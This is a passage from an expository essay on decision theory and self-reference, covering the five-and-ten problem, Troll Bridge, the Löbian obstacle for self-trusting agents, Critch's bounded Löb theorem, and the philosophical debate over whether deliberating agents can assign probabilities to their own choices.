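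The rule blocks the spurious proof. Suppose F proved "if A = 10 then U = 0". F also proves "if A = 10 then U = 10" from the universe's program, and the two together imply that A is not 10. With a long enough search, the agent would find the proof that A is not 10 and, following the rule, take the ten. F could then verify the run and prove A = 10, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove "if A = 10 then U = 0". Garrabrant says that an agent with this rule will, given enough time, prove the correct payoff for each bill, in the discussion below *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of the same material.

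The rule makes the agent a counterpredictive device, and the predictions it acts against are its own proofs. It cannot prove in F what it will choose, but only because a designer built it that way. The original agent did not have this limitation. An outsider who assumes that F is consistent can still prove that the new agent takes the ten.

Garrabrant also points out that the argument for the rule assumes the agent has proved everything that follows from the sentences it has proved. A real theorem prover might prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take 5". The conjunction could then complete the Löbian argument without triggering the rule.

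Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent's uncertainty about its own action does not solve the problem. Even an agent that knows its code perfectly could be wrong about its hardware, so perhaps no real agent is ever certain what it will do. But an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can have the usual trouble within that 95 percent. Uncertainty also does not make the agent's counterfactuals reasonable. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits.

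The survey robot could make the same mistake. Suppose it believes that it will take the southern route with probability 0.999, and that it would go north only if it were damaged. P(north) is now above zero, so the robot can calculate the expected value of going north. But that value is what a damaged robot would earn, say 1 point. The southern route is worth 6 points, so the robot goes south, although an undamaged robot would have earned 10 by going north and turning back. Experience doesn't correct the estimate, because the robot goes north only when it is damaged. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same obstacle for agents that use a logical inductor, a computable process for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. Such agents cannot observe the results of actions they do not take.

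An agent that explores occasionally takes those actions. If the robot randomly goes north on one trip in a hundred, it will find out how an undamaged robot does there. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploratory trips as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. One way to meet this requirement is to have the agent switch to another action whenever it becomes too sure of its choice, which is the chicken rule with probabilities in place of proofs.

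Exploration has drawbacks. Garrabrant notes that an agent without a reset button will sometimes do something irreversible while exploring, such as shutting itself off. An action may also have different results when the agent takes it unpredictably than when it takes it routinely. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished as an anomaly, so exploration would make stealing look profitable. But the interviewer would not hire an agent whose policy was to steal.

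One reader of *Decision Theory* proposed giving every action an infinitely small probability, so that the agent could compare the options without ever exploring. Garrabrant replied with a case in which the agent has a twin that runs the same code. They get 10 each if both take the ten, 5 each if both take the five, and nothing if they differ. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes the ten. Because the twins act alike, the agent can prove that its payoff is 5 + 5*p*. Even if the agent ignores proofs about its own choice, it can also prove by a Löbian argument that its twin takes the five, which makes the payoff 5 − 5*p*. The argument works if the agent takes the five when its formulas conflict, because the twin then does the same.

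The reader answered that the twin would have its own tiny chance of acting differently, so neither could prove that they act alike. That may fix the proposal for this case, but Garrabrant's wider point still holds, since the proposal works only if someone has correctly identified which parts of the world count as the agent.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's Troll Bridge problem, which grew out of results by Sam Eisenstat, shows that the repairs can themselves lead to bad Löbian arguments. An agent can cross a bridge and earn 10 points, or stay where it is and earn nothing. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, and the agent then gets −10. In the version that matters most here, the agent uses probabilities. It gives probability 1 to whatever F proves and 0 to whatever F refutes, and decides as follows:

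1. If the probability of crossing is 0, cross. If the probability of staying is 0, stay.
2. Otherwise take the action with the higher expected value, and stay if they are equal.

The first step is the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that step. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose F proves Q, and suppose that the agent crosses.
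2. The agent is certain of Q, so if it gives crossing any probability above 0, it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It would not then choose to cross.
3. So it must have crossed because the probability of crossing was 0. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. This shows that if F proves Q, then Q is true. F can follow the argument, so F ⊢ □Q → Q, and by Löb's theorem F ⊢ Q.

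Once the agent finds this proof, it stays. It would stay even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point, because it is certain that crossing ends in an explosion. A sensible gambler who thought F was almost certainly consistent would cross.

Random exploration fails in a similar way if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore. Demski states, without giving the proof, that one exploring agent based on a logical inductor might cross safely many times and then stop for good once it finds the Löbian argument.

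Some readers find the agent's reasoning reasonable. If an agent acts only on proofs, it could cross only if it had proved something that depends on its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. This is a good defence of an agent that needs a proof before it acts, but not of the probabilistic agent, which should be able to weigh a small risk of inconsistency against 10 points.

Demski uses the bridge example to test theories of counterfactuals. Few real bridges depend on a traveller's reasons for crossing, and he does not claim that such cases are common. The chicken rule does poorly on this test, but giving up the rule would bring back the spurious proofs, which he considers much more common.

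Eisenstat's original example gives a similar result without the chicken rule. In *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 if it is not. Action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 would yield 10. If the agent takes action 1, Peano arithmetic proves both that it does so and that this yields 10, and so proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic is then inconsistent, so action 1 yields 0. This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0". Yet if Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, action 1 would seem to yield 10.

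Garrabrant had conjectured that genuine counterfactuals have shorter proofs than spurious ones. Eisenstat's example is also evidence against this. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* shows that, when the agent's search is limited, action 1 has a short proof that it yields 0, while any proof that it yields 10 must be longer than the limit. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to revive the conjecture with a different measure, but an update to the post reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to that version too. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that an agent should judge its options by conditional expectations, because otherwise someone could offer it bets on which it is sure to lose. He still describes Troll Bridge as "real and concerning".

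### Trusting one's later reasoning

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for plans that leave a decision to the agent's later self. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. They were studying agents whose decision systems approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their paper, calls these tiling agents.

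Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive the obstacle for an agent that departs from a safe fallback action only if it can prove that some other action is at least as good. Suppose the survey robot works this way, reasons in F, and is considering a plan that leaves the decision at the ridge to its later self. The later self will follow the same procedure, reasoning in a system F′, with turning back as its fallback. Let φ(*a*) be the claim that action *a* is at least as good as turning back.

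1. By inspecting the later self's code, F proves that it will either turn back or take some action *a* for which F′ proves φ(*a*).
2. If it turns back, it obviously does at least as well as its fallback.
3. If it takes another action, F has so far shown only that F′ proves φ(*a*). To infer φ(*a*) itself, F needs the conditional "if F′ proves φ(*a*), then φ(*a*)" for every action *a*.
4. Suppose F′ is the same system as F. By Löb's theorem, F proves this conditional only for those actions for which it already proves φ(*a*). So the robot would have to prove in advance that every possible action is at least as good as turning back, including pressing on until the battery is flat.

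That last claim is false, so a sound F cannot prove it and the argument fails. The robot faces this obstacle even if it never changes its program, because it must also trust the reasoning of a later self with exactly the same code. The later self may reason faultlessly, and a human designer who trusts F may be confident that it does, but the robot cannot prove this in F by this argument.

If a designer extended F with axioms that assert these conditionals about the extended system itself, that system would prove its own consistency and so, by Gödel's second theorem, be inconsistent.

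Fallenstein and Soares show how an agent could go wrong by trusting its later self's proofs too much. Their example is an agent that wants someone to press a button but does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that waiting still leads to the button being pressed. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it can wait. Every later self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory presses the button because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from completing this argument.

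An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving each successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds to T₀ every conditional of the form "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₇ can trust a successor that reasons in T₆, which can trust one that reasons in T₅. After seven steps, the latest successor has only T₀ and cannot use this method to approve another. If the survey robot started with T₁₀₀₀ and handed a decision to a successor every hour, it would reach T₀ in just under 42 days. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this solution satisfactory.

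They consider another sequence, due to Fallenstein, more promising. In this infinite sequence of sound theories, each can trust the next, so the agent never runs out of successors. The trust covers claims that a decidable condition holds at every time, such as "at no time does the battery run flat". It can also cover comparisons between the total rewards of two actions, if the agent can compute the rewards and gives less weight to later ones. It does not in general cover claims that something will eventually happen, such as "the robot will get home some day", which is the kind of claim the procrastinating agent relied on.

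How easily a planner can evaluate a later step depends on how the step is written. If the plan is to turn back whenever the battery reads below half, F can prove that the robot will follow that rule. The obstacle arises when the plan is to do whatever the robot can prove best when the time comes, because the robot has to trust proofs it has not yet seen. A designer could avoid this by limiting the robot's later choice to a few actions and having it check each one before it sets out.

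The Löbian obstacle also depends on the demand for proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) report that Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would approve of successors like themselves. They sketch some basic results showing such approval for agents that maximise expected utility. But reasoning with probabilities does not guarantee good plans. Fallenstein and Soares note that one system designed to avoid the obstacle with probabilities allows the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

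### Whether finite agents need this arithmetic

All of these arguments use a system with enough arithmetic for Löb's theorem. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard argues that an agent doesn't need such a system. According to the physics he cites, the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits. The universe therefore has finitely many possible states, and for a given limit on its size there are finitely many possible histories, policies and agent programs. A statement about all of them is a very long but finite list of separate statements joined by "and". A theory of such objects can be consistent, complete and decidable, so the agent avoids the problems that come with Peano arithmetic.

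Hibbard is right about the logic, but an agent inside the universe can't practically check every case. A memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, twice the number of bits in the universe on Hibbard's lower estimate, which leaves out gravity. He accepts that the more serious problems are inaccurate models and limits on memory and speed.

His alternative is an agent that learns what its actions are worth without having to prove anything about its later selves. After *t* steps it looks back at each earlier action and calculates how well things went from then on. For the action at step *i*, the value is

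(*u*ᵢ + γ*u*ᵢ₊₁ + … + γ^(*t*−*i*)*u*ₜ) / (1 − γ^(*t*−*i*+1)),

where *u*ⱼ is the utility at step *j* and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later utilities lose weight. Dividing makes up for the fact that the record has not gone on forever. For example, if γ is 0.5 and the utilities since the action have been 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, the weighted sum is 1.05. Dividing by 0.875 gives a value of 1.2, out of a possible 2.

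The agent adds these values to its record as if they were observations. It then looks for a program that explains the whole record well, preferring shorter ones, and uses that program to predict the value of each possible next action. It takes the action with the highest predicted value. The program is a self-model because it has to reproduce the agent's calculations of value as well as events in the world. Hibbard compares this with chess, where the known relation between search depth and playing strength lets people predict how well an improved program will play before they build it.

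This agent avoids the Löbian obstacle because it does not need a proof that its later self is reliable. It could learn from past trips that leaving decisions until it reaches the ridge usually turns out well. But its estimates still depend on what it has tried. If it has never taken the ten-dollar bill, its record contains no value for doing so, and the shortest program that fits the record may give a poor estimate. Its decision rule includes no exploration, so the agent could keep taking the five-dollar bill.

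Critch's theorem shows that Löbian arguments do not require unlimited proof searches. Write □ₖφ for "F proves φ in at most *k* characters". Suppose that *p*(*k*) is a statement about a number *k*, and that *f* is a computable function that grows fast enough. The theorem is:

If F ⊢ for all *k*, □_*f*(*k*) *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*), then there is a number *m* such that F ⊢ for all *k* > *m*, *p*(*k*).

How fast *f* must grow depends on how the length of a proof compares with the length of a proof in F that the first proof exists. Critch expects the second length to grow only in proportion to the first in a practical proof system, in which case *f*(*k*) = *k* is more than enough.

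Critch's main example is FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if it can prove, in at most *k* characters, that the opponent will cooperate with it. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if *k* is large. To see why, let *p*(*k*) be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". By FairBot's rule, a short enough proof of *p*(*k*) makes *p*(*k*) true, so the theorem applies for large *k*. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen in this game, where each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. All of them either expected both programs to defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

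The five-and-ten agent has the same structure. Let *p*(*k*) be the sentence P for an agent that searches for proofs of up to *k* characters. If the agent finds a proof of *p*(*k*), it takes the five, which makes *p*(*k*) true. So F proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. One general proof covers all these cases, and adapting it to a particular *k* adds little more than the digits needed to write *k*. For large *k*, the proof fits within the agent's limit, so the agent finds it and takes the five. A limit on the search protects the agent only if the limit is below the threshold, and Critch gives no figure for that threshold.

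Limiting the length of proofs helps with the Löbian obstacle in principle. For any particular claim φ, F can prove "if φ has a proof of at most 100 characters, then φ is true". If φ has such a proof, F proves φ. If it does not, F can establish this by checking every possible text up to that length. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of exactly 100 characters, far more than the 10¹²⁰ bits in Hibbard's universe. A short general argument covering all limits would avoid the search, but by Critch's theorem F has such an argument only if it already proves the claim for every large enough limit.

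Critch's result does not refute Hibbard, because it assumes a system that can represent every computable function, which Hibbard's finite theory cannot do. But an agent that gives up such systems also loses the short general proofs that would save it from checking each case. As an alternative, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics of belief designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but it leaves open whether agents that use them would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

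The Löbian obstacle therefore remains a serious problem for an agent that requires a general proof before it trusts its later reasoning, but it gives other agents no reason to distrust their later reasoning. The five-and-ten problem is harder to avoid, because even an agent that learns from experience and doesn't rely on spurious proofs must assign values to options it has never taken. Neither problem shows that an agent must be uncertain about its own action, since the agent that takes the five can prove that it will.

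## The view that deciding excludes predicting one's own choice

An agent that can prove it will take the five-dollar bill has, in one sense, nothing left to decide. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), the philosopher Isaac Levi holds that an agent is choosing between two options only while both remain possible as far as it knows. He and Wolfgang Spohn also defended the stronger claim that an agent making up its mind should not assign any probabilities to its options, even intermediate ones such as 0.7 and 0.3.

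An act credence is the probability an agent gives, while deliberating, to its choosing a particular option. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates two theses about act credences:

- Weak thesis: an agent that is choosing does not give any of its options probability 0 or 1.
- Strong thesis: an agent that is choosing does not give any of its options any probability.

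Levi corrects the wording of the weak thesis to say that the agent must regard each option as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing it is certain of rules the option out. If the agent had infinitely many equally likely options, each would have probability 0 and could still be a serious possibility. With two options, the correction makes little difference.

Both theses rest on what it is to make a decision, not on limits of memory, speed or proof, so a perfect self-model would not remove the restriction. Both allow an engineer to predict the survey robot's choice while the robot is making it, and allow the robot to predict the choice beforehand. Rabinowicz also mentions a milder reading, on which one part of the mind keeps the forecast and the part that decides does not use it. The robot that keeps its forecast in a file its steering program never opens fits this reading.

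### The betting argument

A common way to measure how strongly someone believes something is to see what bets they accept. Suppose a bet pays 200 if it rains, and a person is equally willing to buy or sell it for 90. Her betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and many theorists take that to be her probability.

Suppose an agent can do A, which is worth 10 to it, or B, which is worth 9. Someone offers it a bet that costs 2 and pays 5 if it does B.

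| | Does A | Does B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the bet | 10 | 9 |
| Takes the bet | 10 − 2 = 8 | 9 − 2 + 5 = 12 |

The best result is 12, so the agent takes the bet and does B. An observer who treated the bet as a measure of belief would infer that the agent had thought B at least 40 percent (2/5) likely. But the agent may have had no inclination towards B until the bet gave it a reason to do B.

The agent accepts any bet on B whose net gain is more than 1, whatever the betting rate. A bet that costs 0.4 and pays 1 has the same rate of 0.4, but taking it and doing B is worth only 9.6, so the agent refuses and does A. A bet that costs 20 and pays 23 has a worse rate, about 0.87, but taking it and doing B is again worth 12, so the agent accepts. Spohn concluded in 1977 that an agent has no betting rate for its own acts, and so no probability for them.

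In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) find the same gap in Frank Ramsey's theory from the 1920s, which defines degrees of belief by the gambles an agent prefers. They compare Ramsey's agent to someone setting a bank of switches, each of which accepts or declines a gamble. The settings show what the agent believes about the world, but a further gamble on one of the settings shows nothing about belief because it only adds a reward for choosing that setting.

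Rabinowicz points out that taking the bet and doing B are separate acts, so Spohn's argument needs the agent to be sure it will do B once it has taken the bet. If the agent takes the bet that costs 2 and then does B with probability *r*, it can expect 12*r* + 8(1 − *r*), which is more than 10 only if *r* is above 0.5. For the bet that costs 20, *r* must be above 10/11, or about 0.91. The price therefore matters to an agent with doubts about itself. An agent without doubts must be certain that it will act rationally. If it can also work out which act is rational, it is certain what it will do, and under the weak thesis it would then have no choice to make.

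A more modest version of the argument avoids this difficulty. If the offer of a bet makes the agent more likely to do B, then its response to the offer cannot measure how likely it thought B was before. Rabinowicz accepts this, but concludes that probabilities and betting rates can differ. Hájek gives an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it. His confidence would then drop, but that doesn't mean he had none before the offer.

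There may even be a bet that would measure an agent's probability for its own act. Rabinowicz imagines an agent that agrees to a price for a bet on B without any idea whether it will have to buy the bet or sell it, so the agreement gives it no reason to do B or to avoid it. Suppose its probability for B is 0.3 and the bet pays 10. At a price of 4, buying is worth −1 on average and selling is worth 1. At a price of 3, both are worth 0. An agent that judges the agreement by the worse of its two sides accepts only a price of 3, and dividing that price by the payout of 10 gives its probability. Rabinowicz admits that real agents would almost never be so completely ignorant of which side they will get, but this only shows that the probability is hard to measure, not that it doesn't exist.

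### Levi's argument from the purpose of rules of choice

Levi's argument is about what happens if an agent uses its act credences to set its betting rates. He says he never meant to show that act credences are contradictory. In this example, A is still worth 10 and B is still worth 9, but the agent is now offered a bet that pays 5 if it does A.

1. The agent now has four options, because it can do either act with or without the bet.
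2. At any price up to 5, taking the bet and doing A is worth at least 10, and both ways of doing B are worth 9 or less.
3. So the agent should be willing to pay as much as 5 for a bet that pays 5, which is a betting rate of 1.
4. If its betting rate is its probability, it is certain that it will do A.
5. By the weak thesis, B is then no longer one of its options.

The same reasoning removes every inferior option before the agent has chosen. A rule such as "maximise expected utility" would then never exclude anything, because the only options left would be the ones it permits. Levi thinks such a rule must sometimes exclude something to guide anyone, so he gives up act credences.

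Rabinowicz objects to the third step. The agent's willingness to do A and take the bet together does not show that it would take the bet considered alone. If it has any doubt that it will do A, paying 5 for a chance to win 5 risks a loss with no chance of a gain. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if she might stay in her lane.

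Levi replies that "take the bet and do A" is by assumption one of the agent's options, and an agent with an option is sure that choosing it will bring it about. An agent that considers the bet alone, unsure whether A will follow, is at that moment predicting whether it will do A rather than choosing between A and B, and Levi does not object to such predictions.

The reply saves the third step but weakens the fourth. An agent that controls both the bet and the act will pay 5 however likely it thought A was beforehand, because it can make sure of winning. Levi agrees that a betting rate in this setting does not reveal a degree of belief. His case then depends on the further claim that a probability is useless if it is not used to calculate expected values.

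Hájek has a more damaging objection, which does not involve bets. An agent can be certain that it will choose the best option without knowing which option that is. While the robot is adding up the points for each route, it can be sure that it will take the better one, but as far as it knows, that could be either route. Its rule of choice can therefore still rule out one of them. Levi could reply that he means an ideally rational agent, which sees at once which option is best. But such an agent would not need to deliberate, as Hájek points out, so a thesis about deliberation would not apply to it.

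### Whether act credences have a use

Spohn also had a simpler argument. To choose well, an agent needs to know how good each act *a* would be, which is usually written

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) U(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the possible states *s* of the world. The formula contains the probability of each state given the act, but not the probability of the act. The agent does what it likes best, however likely or unlikely that was. Spohn saw no point in crediting it with a number that its decision never uses.

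Spohn is right that the formula does not require act credences. The usual definition of P(*s* | *a*) needs a value for P(*a*), but Ramsey thought that one can have a degree of belief in *s* given *a* without having one in *a*. Rabinowicz and Hájek, who oppose Spohn's conclusion, also accept that conditional probabilities can exist without a value for P(*a*).

It doesn't follow that an agent should discard its estimates of what it will choose. If the robot estimated yesterday from its logs that it would go north with probability 0.7, the logs are just as reliable after it starts to deliberate. Rabinowicz adds that the estimate may be useful. An agent can save time by thinking less about a poor-looking option it is unlikely to take. In some problems, the agent's leaning towards an option is also evidence about the world. In the puzzle called Death in Damascus, Death waits in one of two towns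 and is good at predicting where people will go. The more an agent expects to go to one town, the more reason it has to go to the other. Spohn answered that these are facts about the process of deliberating, which decision theory was never meant to cover.

The philosopher James Joyce made act credences part of deliberation. Liu and Price describe his model, in which the agent has a probability for *deciding* to do A and is sure that deciding on A would make it do A. Its confidence that it will decide on A rises when A looks better than the alternatives and falls when A looks worse. Deliberation normally ends when the agent is certain of one decision. If the agent is also sure that deciding against A would prevent A, then a 0.7 probability of deciding on A gives it a 0.7 probability of doing A. These changes in confidence may look like wishful thinking, since no new evidence about the agent's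 past or circumstances supports them. Joyce replies that the beliefs make themselves true, so the agent gains evidence for each one by adopting it. In his theory, an act's probability helps explain what causes the act but is not a reason to do it, and he rejects any reasoning of the form "I am likely to do A, so I should do A".

Hájek finds the most uses for act credences, the probabilities an agent assigns to her own possible actions. In the standard account of a correlated equilibrium, a way for players in a game to coordinate by following a shared signal, the players have probabilities for everyone's actions, including their own. Other parts of game theory give each player a small probability of making a slip. Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius model deliberation as a series of changes in act credences. Hájek also argues that people compare the likelihoods of their options while they are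 still undecided. A diner who hasn't chosen her wine can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port.

Levi knew of some of these uses and drew the opposite conclusion. He says that needing act credences counts against a theory, and he rejects Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the cases in which causal decision theory disagrees with it, and the argument that rational players reach a correlated equilibrium. Hájek's list therefore won't persuade someone willing to give up all of these. But it does mean Spohn cannot take it as obvious that act credences have no use.

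The strong thesis also has a cost, because a missing probability spreads to other events. If an event E is more or less likely depending on whether the agent does A, then

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)].

Suppose the robot thinks it has a 0.3 chance of damaging a wheel if it goes north and a 0.1 chance if it goes south. If it also gives damage an overall probability of 0.24, then its probability of going north must be (0.24 − 0.1)/(0.3 − 0.1), or 0.7. The strong thesis says it cannot have a probability for its own choice, so it cannot have an overall probability of damage either. Spohn and Levi accept this consequence. It is less serious than it sounds, because the robot still has the 0.3 and 0.1 it needs to compare the routes.

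### What Vavova, Liu and Price would keep

In *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply published alongside Hájek's paper, Vavova thinks Hájek refutes the usual arguments but overlooks why anyone found the thesis attractive. Her main example, from Berislav Marušić, is a woman who is thinking about running a marathon but has kept only about 30 percent of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she will keep this one, she ignores her record, but if she believes she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run.

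Vavova compares her with a strong-willed runner who has a 30 percent chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. The runner can't decide to win the lottery, but the woman can decide to keep training. Vavova argues that the same probability should affect a person's thinking differently when success is up to that person. Someone who treats their own resolution like a lottery ticket treats something they control as if they didn't control it. The record still matters because it shows that the task is hard, so deliberation complicates prediction without ruling it out. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit, for example, can arrange for help.

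It is unclear how a planner should put this into numbers. Vavova suggests that the woman might give failure a lower probability than its objective chance, or hold her estimate less firmly than the runner holds his. But the past attempts in her record were also up to her, and she failed at 70 percent of them, so her control over the outcome is no reason to expect better this time unless something else has changed. The example is also mostly about the months of training after the decision, while Levi's thesis is about the decision itself.

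Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, look for what is true in the thesis about the decision itself. They begin with Rabinowicz and Hájek's complaint that act credences would have to vanish when deliberation starts and return when it ends. Liu and Price answer that such gaps are common. For example, a detective was 75 percent sure before lunch that the butler did it, but has since found new evidence and is still thinking about it. It would be misleading to report that she is 75 percent sure, and she does not have a new figure yet. The example shows that a gap can be harmless, but not that there must be one. As Liu and Price acknowledge, she could keep the old figure in mind and mark it as out of date.

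Liu and Price's main point relies on what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look at the weather, not at your own mind. They apply Richard Moran's explanation of this to action. Suppose a guesthouse owner asks whether you will have toast this morning, and also whether you expect to order it. You answer the first question by thinking about toast. While you are deciding, the second question gives you nothing else to consider, because your expectation will come from your decision. If she instead asks what you expect to order tomorrow, you can consult your habits.

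This also explains a case that Hájek considers a problem for the thesis. Suppose you know all about an agent's situation and estimate that she will probably accept a job. Then you discover that the agent is you. Hájek finds it odd that your estimate should vanish. On Liu and Price's account, you may still remember the estimate, but you can no longer use it to settle the question, because you now have to answer it by deciding.

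This much of the thesis seems right, and Joyce accepts something very close to it. He holds that a deliberating agent is entitled to ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price conclude that his disagreement with Levi is mostly about words, because what Joyce calls a belief about one's decision Ramsey would call a partly formed intention. They also grant that a phone in the agent's pocket could predict her order from her past ones. Whether that prediction counts as *her* credence depends on whether "the agent" includes the phone. The same question arises for the robot with the forecast file, and the answer makes no difference to what the robot should do. In Death in Damascus, however, a substantive question remains after the terms are chosen, because the forecast is evidence about where Death is waiting.

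### Gaifman's acyclicity principle

The logician Haim Gaifman reached a similar restriction in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999) by comparing certain decisions with the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). In his main example, Adam can take one box containing $10 or two such boxes. Mr Z., whom Adam trusts completely, promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally.

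Without the promise, taking both boxes is rational, so Adam considers taking only one to earn the bonus. But if he expects that act to bring $110, it is rational and earns no bonus. The same thing happens if he takes both boxes in the hope of the bonus. Whichever he chooses, he will wish he had chosen the other.

Gaifman's remedy is a principle of acyclicity, which bars agents from using their own choice as a premise in making it. Whether Adam gets the bonus depends on what he chooses and why, so he has to leave the promise out of his reasoning. He then takes both boxes and gets $20. The principle also rules out the argument that, if taking both boxes is the only rational choice, taking one is irrational and so would seem to earn the bonus. That argument again uses the verdict on Adam's choice as a reason for choosing.

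The principle applies even where there is no contradiction. Suppose that Mr Z. promises Adam $100 for acting *rationally*. Adam takes both boxes, which hold $10 each, expects $120 and gets it. But the bonus can't add to his reasons for taking both. If the second box were locked and a locksmith charged $11 to open it, paying $11 for $10 would be foolish, so Adam would lose the bonus by paying.

In a more realistic case, the prophet Cassandra warns a man against an action and predicts that he will ignore her. Her record is good enough that he is inclined to listen. But if he listens, her prediction is false, and that mistake may leave him without enough reason to trust the warning. If he ignores her, she has been right again, which is a reason to listen. Gaifman says it is less obvious in this case which information the man should leave out.

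According to Gaifman, the principle implies the rules that Levi and Spohn proposed about predicting one's own choices, and also limits the probabilities an agent may start with. It also seems to rule out the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, since that proof relies on the agent taking the five. A designer would still have to find out which theorems depend on the agent's choice in this way, because a theorem's wording doesn't show it.

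The drawback is that the agent must disregard information that may be reliable. After Adam has acted, anyone can check whether he met Mr Z.'s condition. A man who takes one box on a whim, believing it is the worse choice, gets $110, while Adam reasons correctly and gets $20. An onlooker may use the promise to predict both results. Gaifman accepts this, since the promise is unusable only for a rational agent who is still deciding.

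### Present choices and later ones

Planning depends on forecasting later choices, and most defenders of the thesis do not apply it to those choices. Levi held that an agent can take the same predictive attitude to its own future choices as to other people's. Ramsey and Joyce also limited their claims to the choice an agent is making now. Spohn seems to have considered a wider restriction in 1978, but by 1999 he allowed probabilities for future acts. Frederic Schick is an exception. He argued that people can agonise over a future choice in advance, so that it is already an option for them, and he applied the weak thesis to such choices.

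Rabinowicz uses a two-player game to show what an agent would lose if it could not forecast its later choices. X moves first and can stop, which gives each player 9. If X continues, Y can stop, which gives both players 0. If Y also continues, X moves again, and each player gets 10 if X continues and 0 if X stops. X should continue at the start only if the chance that Y will continue and that X itself will then continue again is above 0.9. If X gives each of those two moves an independent chance of 0.9, continuing is worth 8.1, so X should take the 9.

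The survey robot is in the same position at base camp. Under the strong thesis, it has no probability for going north. It therefore has no unconditional probability for turning back at the ridge, because it will reach the ridge only if it goes north. But the value of the northern route, 10*p*, depends on the probability that it turns back *given* that it goes north, and the thesis rules out only unconditional probabilities. If *p* is 0.8, the robot can work out that the northern route is worth 8 points and the southern one 6. Once it is at the ridge, the 0.8 no longer helps it decide whether to turn back.

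The robot's present choice includes only what it can settle now. If it can lock its steering at base camp so that it must turn back, then turning back is part of the option it is choosing, and it doesn't need to predict whether it will. If it can only intend to turn back, the decision at the ridge is a separate one, which it has to predict. Levi makes the same distinction when he rejects the common assumption that choosing a whole strategy at the outset is equivalent to making its choices one at a time.

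## The view that an agent can hold consistent probabilities about its own actions

Logical inductors and reflective oracles both give consistent probabilities for an agent's own actions, even when the agent acts against every forecast of its behaviour. The diagonal argument suggests that such probabilities might be contradictory, since no forecast of that agent seems able to be right. Levi held that an agent has no use for probabilities of its own options while it is choosing, but he did not claim that they are contradictory. Other researchers have defined agents that plan with a probabilistic self-model, and reflective oracles supply one of the conditions those agents need.

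### How probability removes the contradiction

If an agent always does the opposite of what it is told it will do, any yes-or-no forecast it receives is false. Suppose the forecast is instead a number *p*, the probability that the agent does 1 rather than 0, and let *f*(*p*) be the probability that it does 1 after receiving that forecast. The forecast is right if *f*(*p*) = *p*. An agent with *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p* is still contrary, because it becomes less likely to take an action as the forecast probability of that action rises, but the forecast *p* = 1/2 is right about it.

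If *f* has no jumps, there is always at least one correct forecast, for the same reason that Simon's pollster could publish a correct forecast of a vote.

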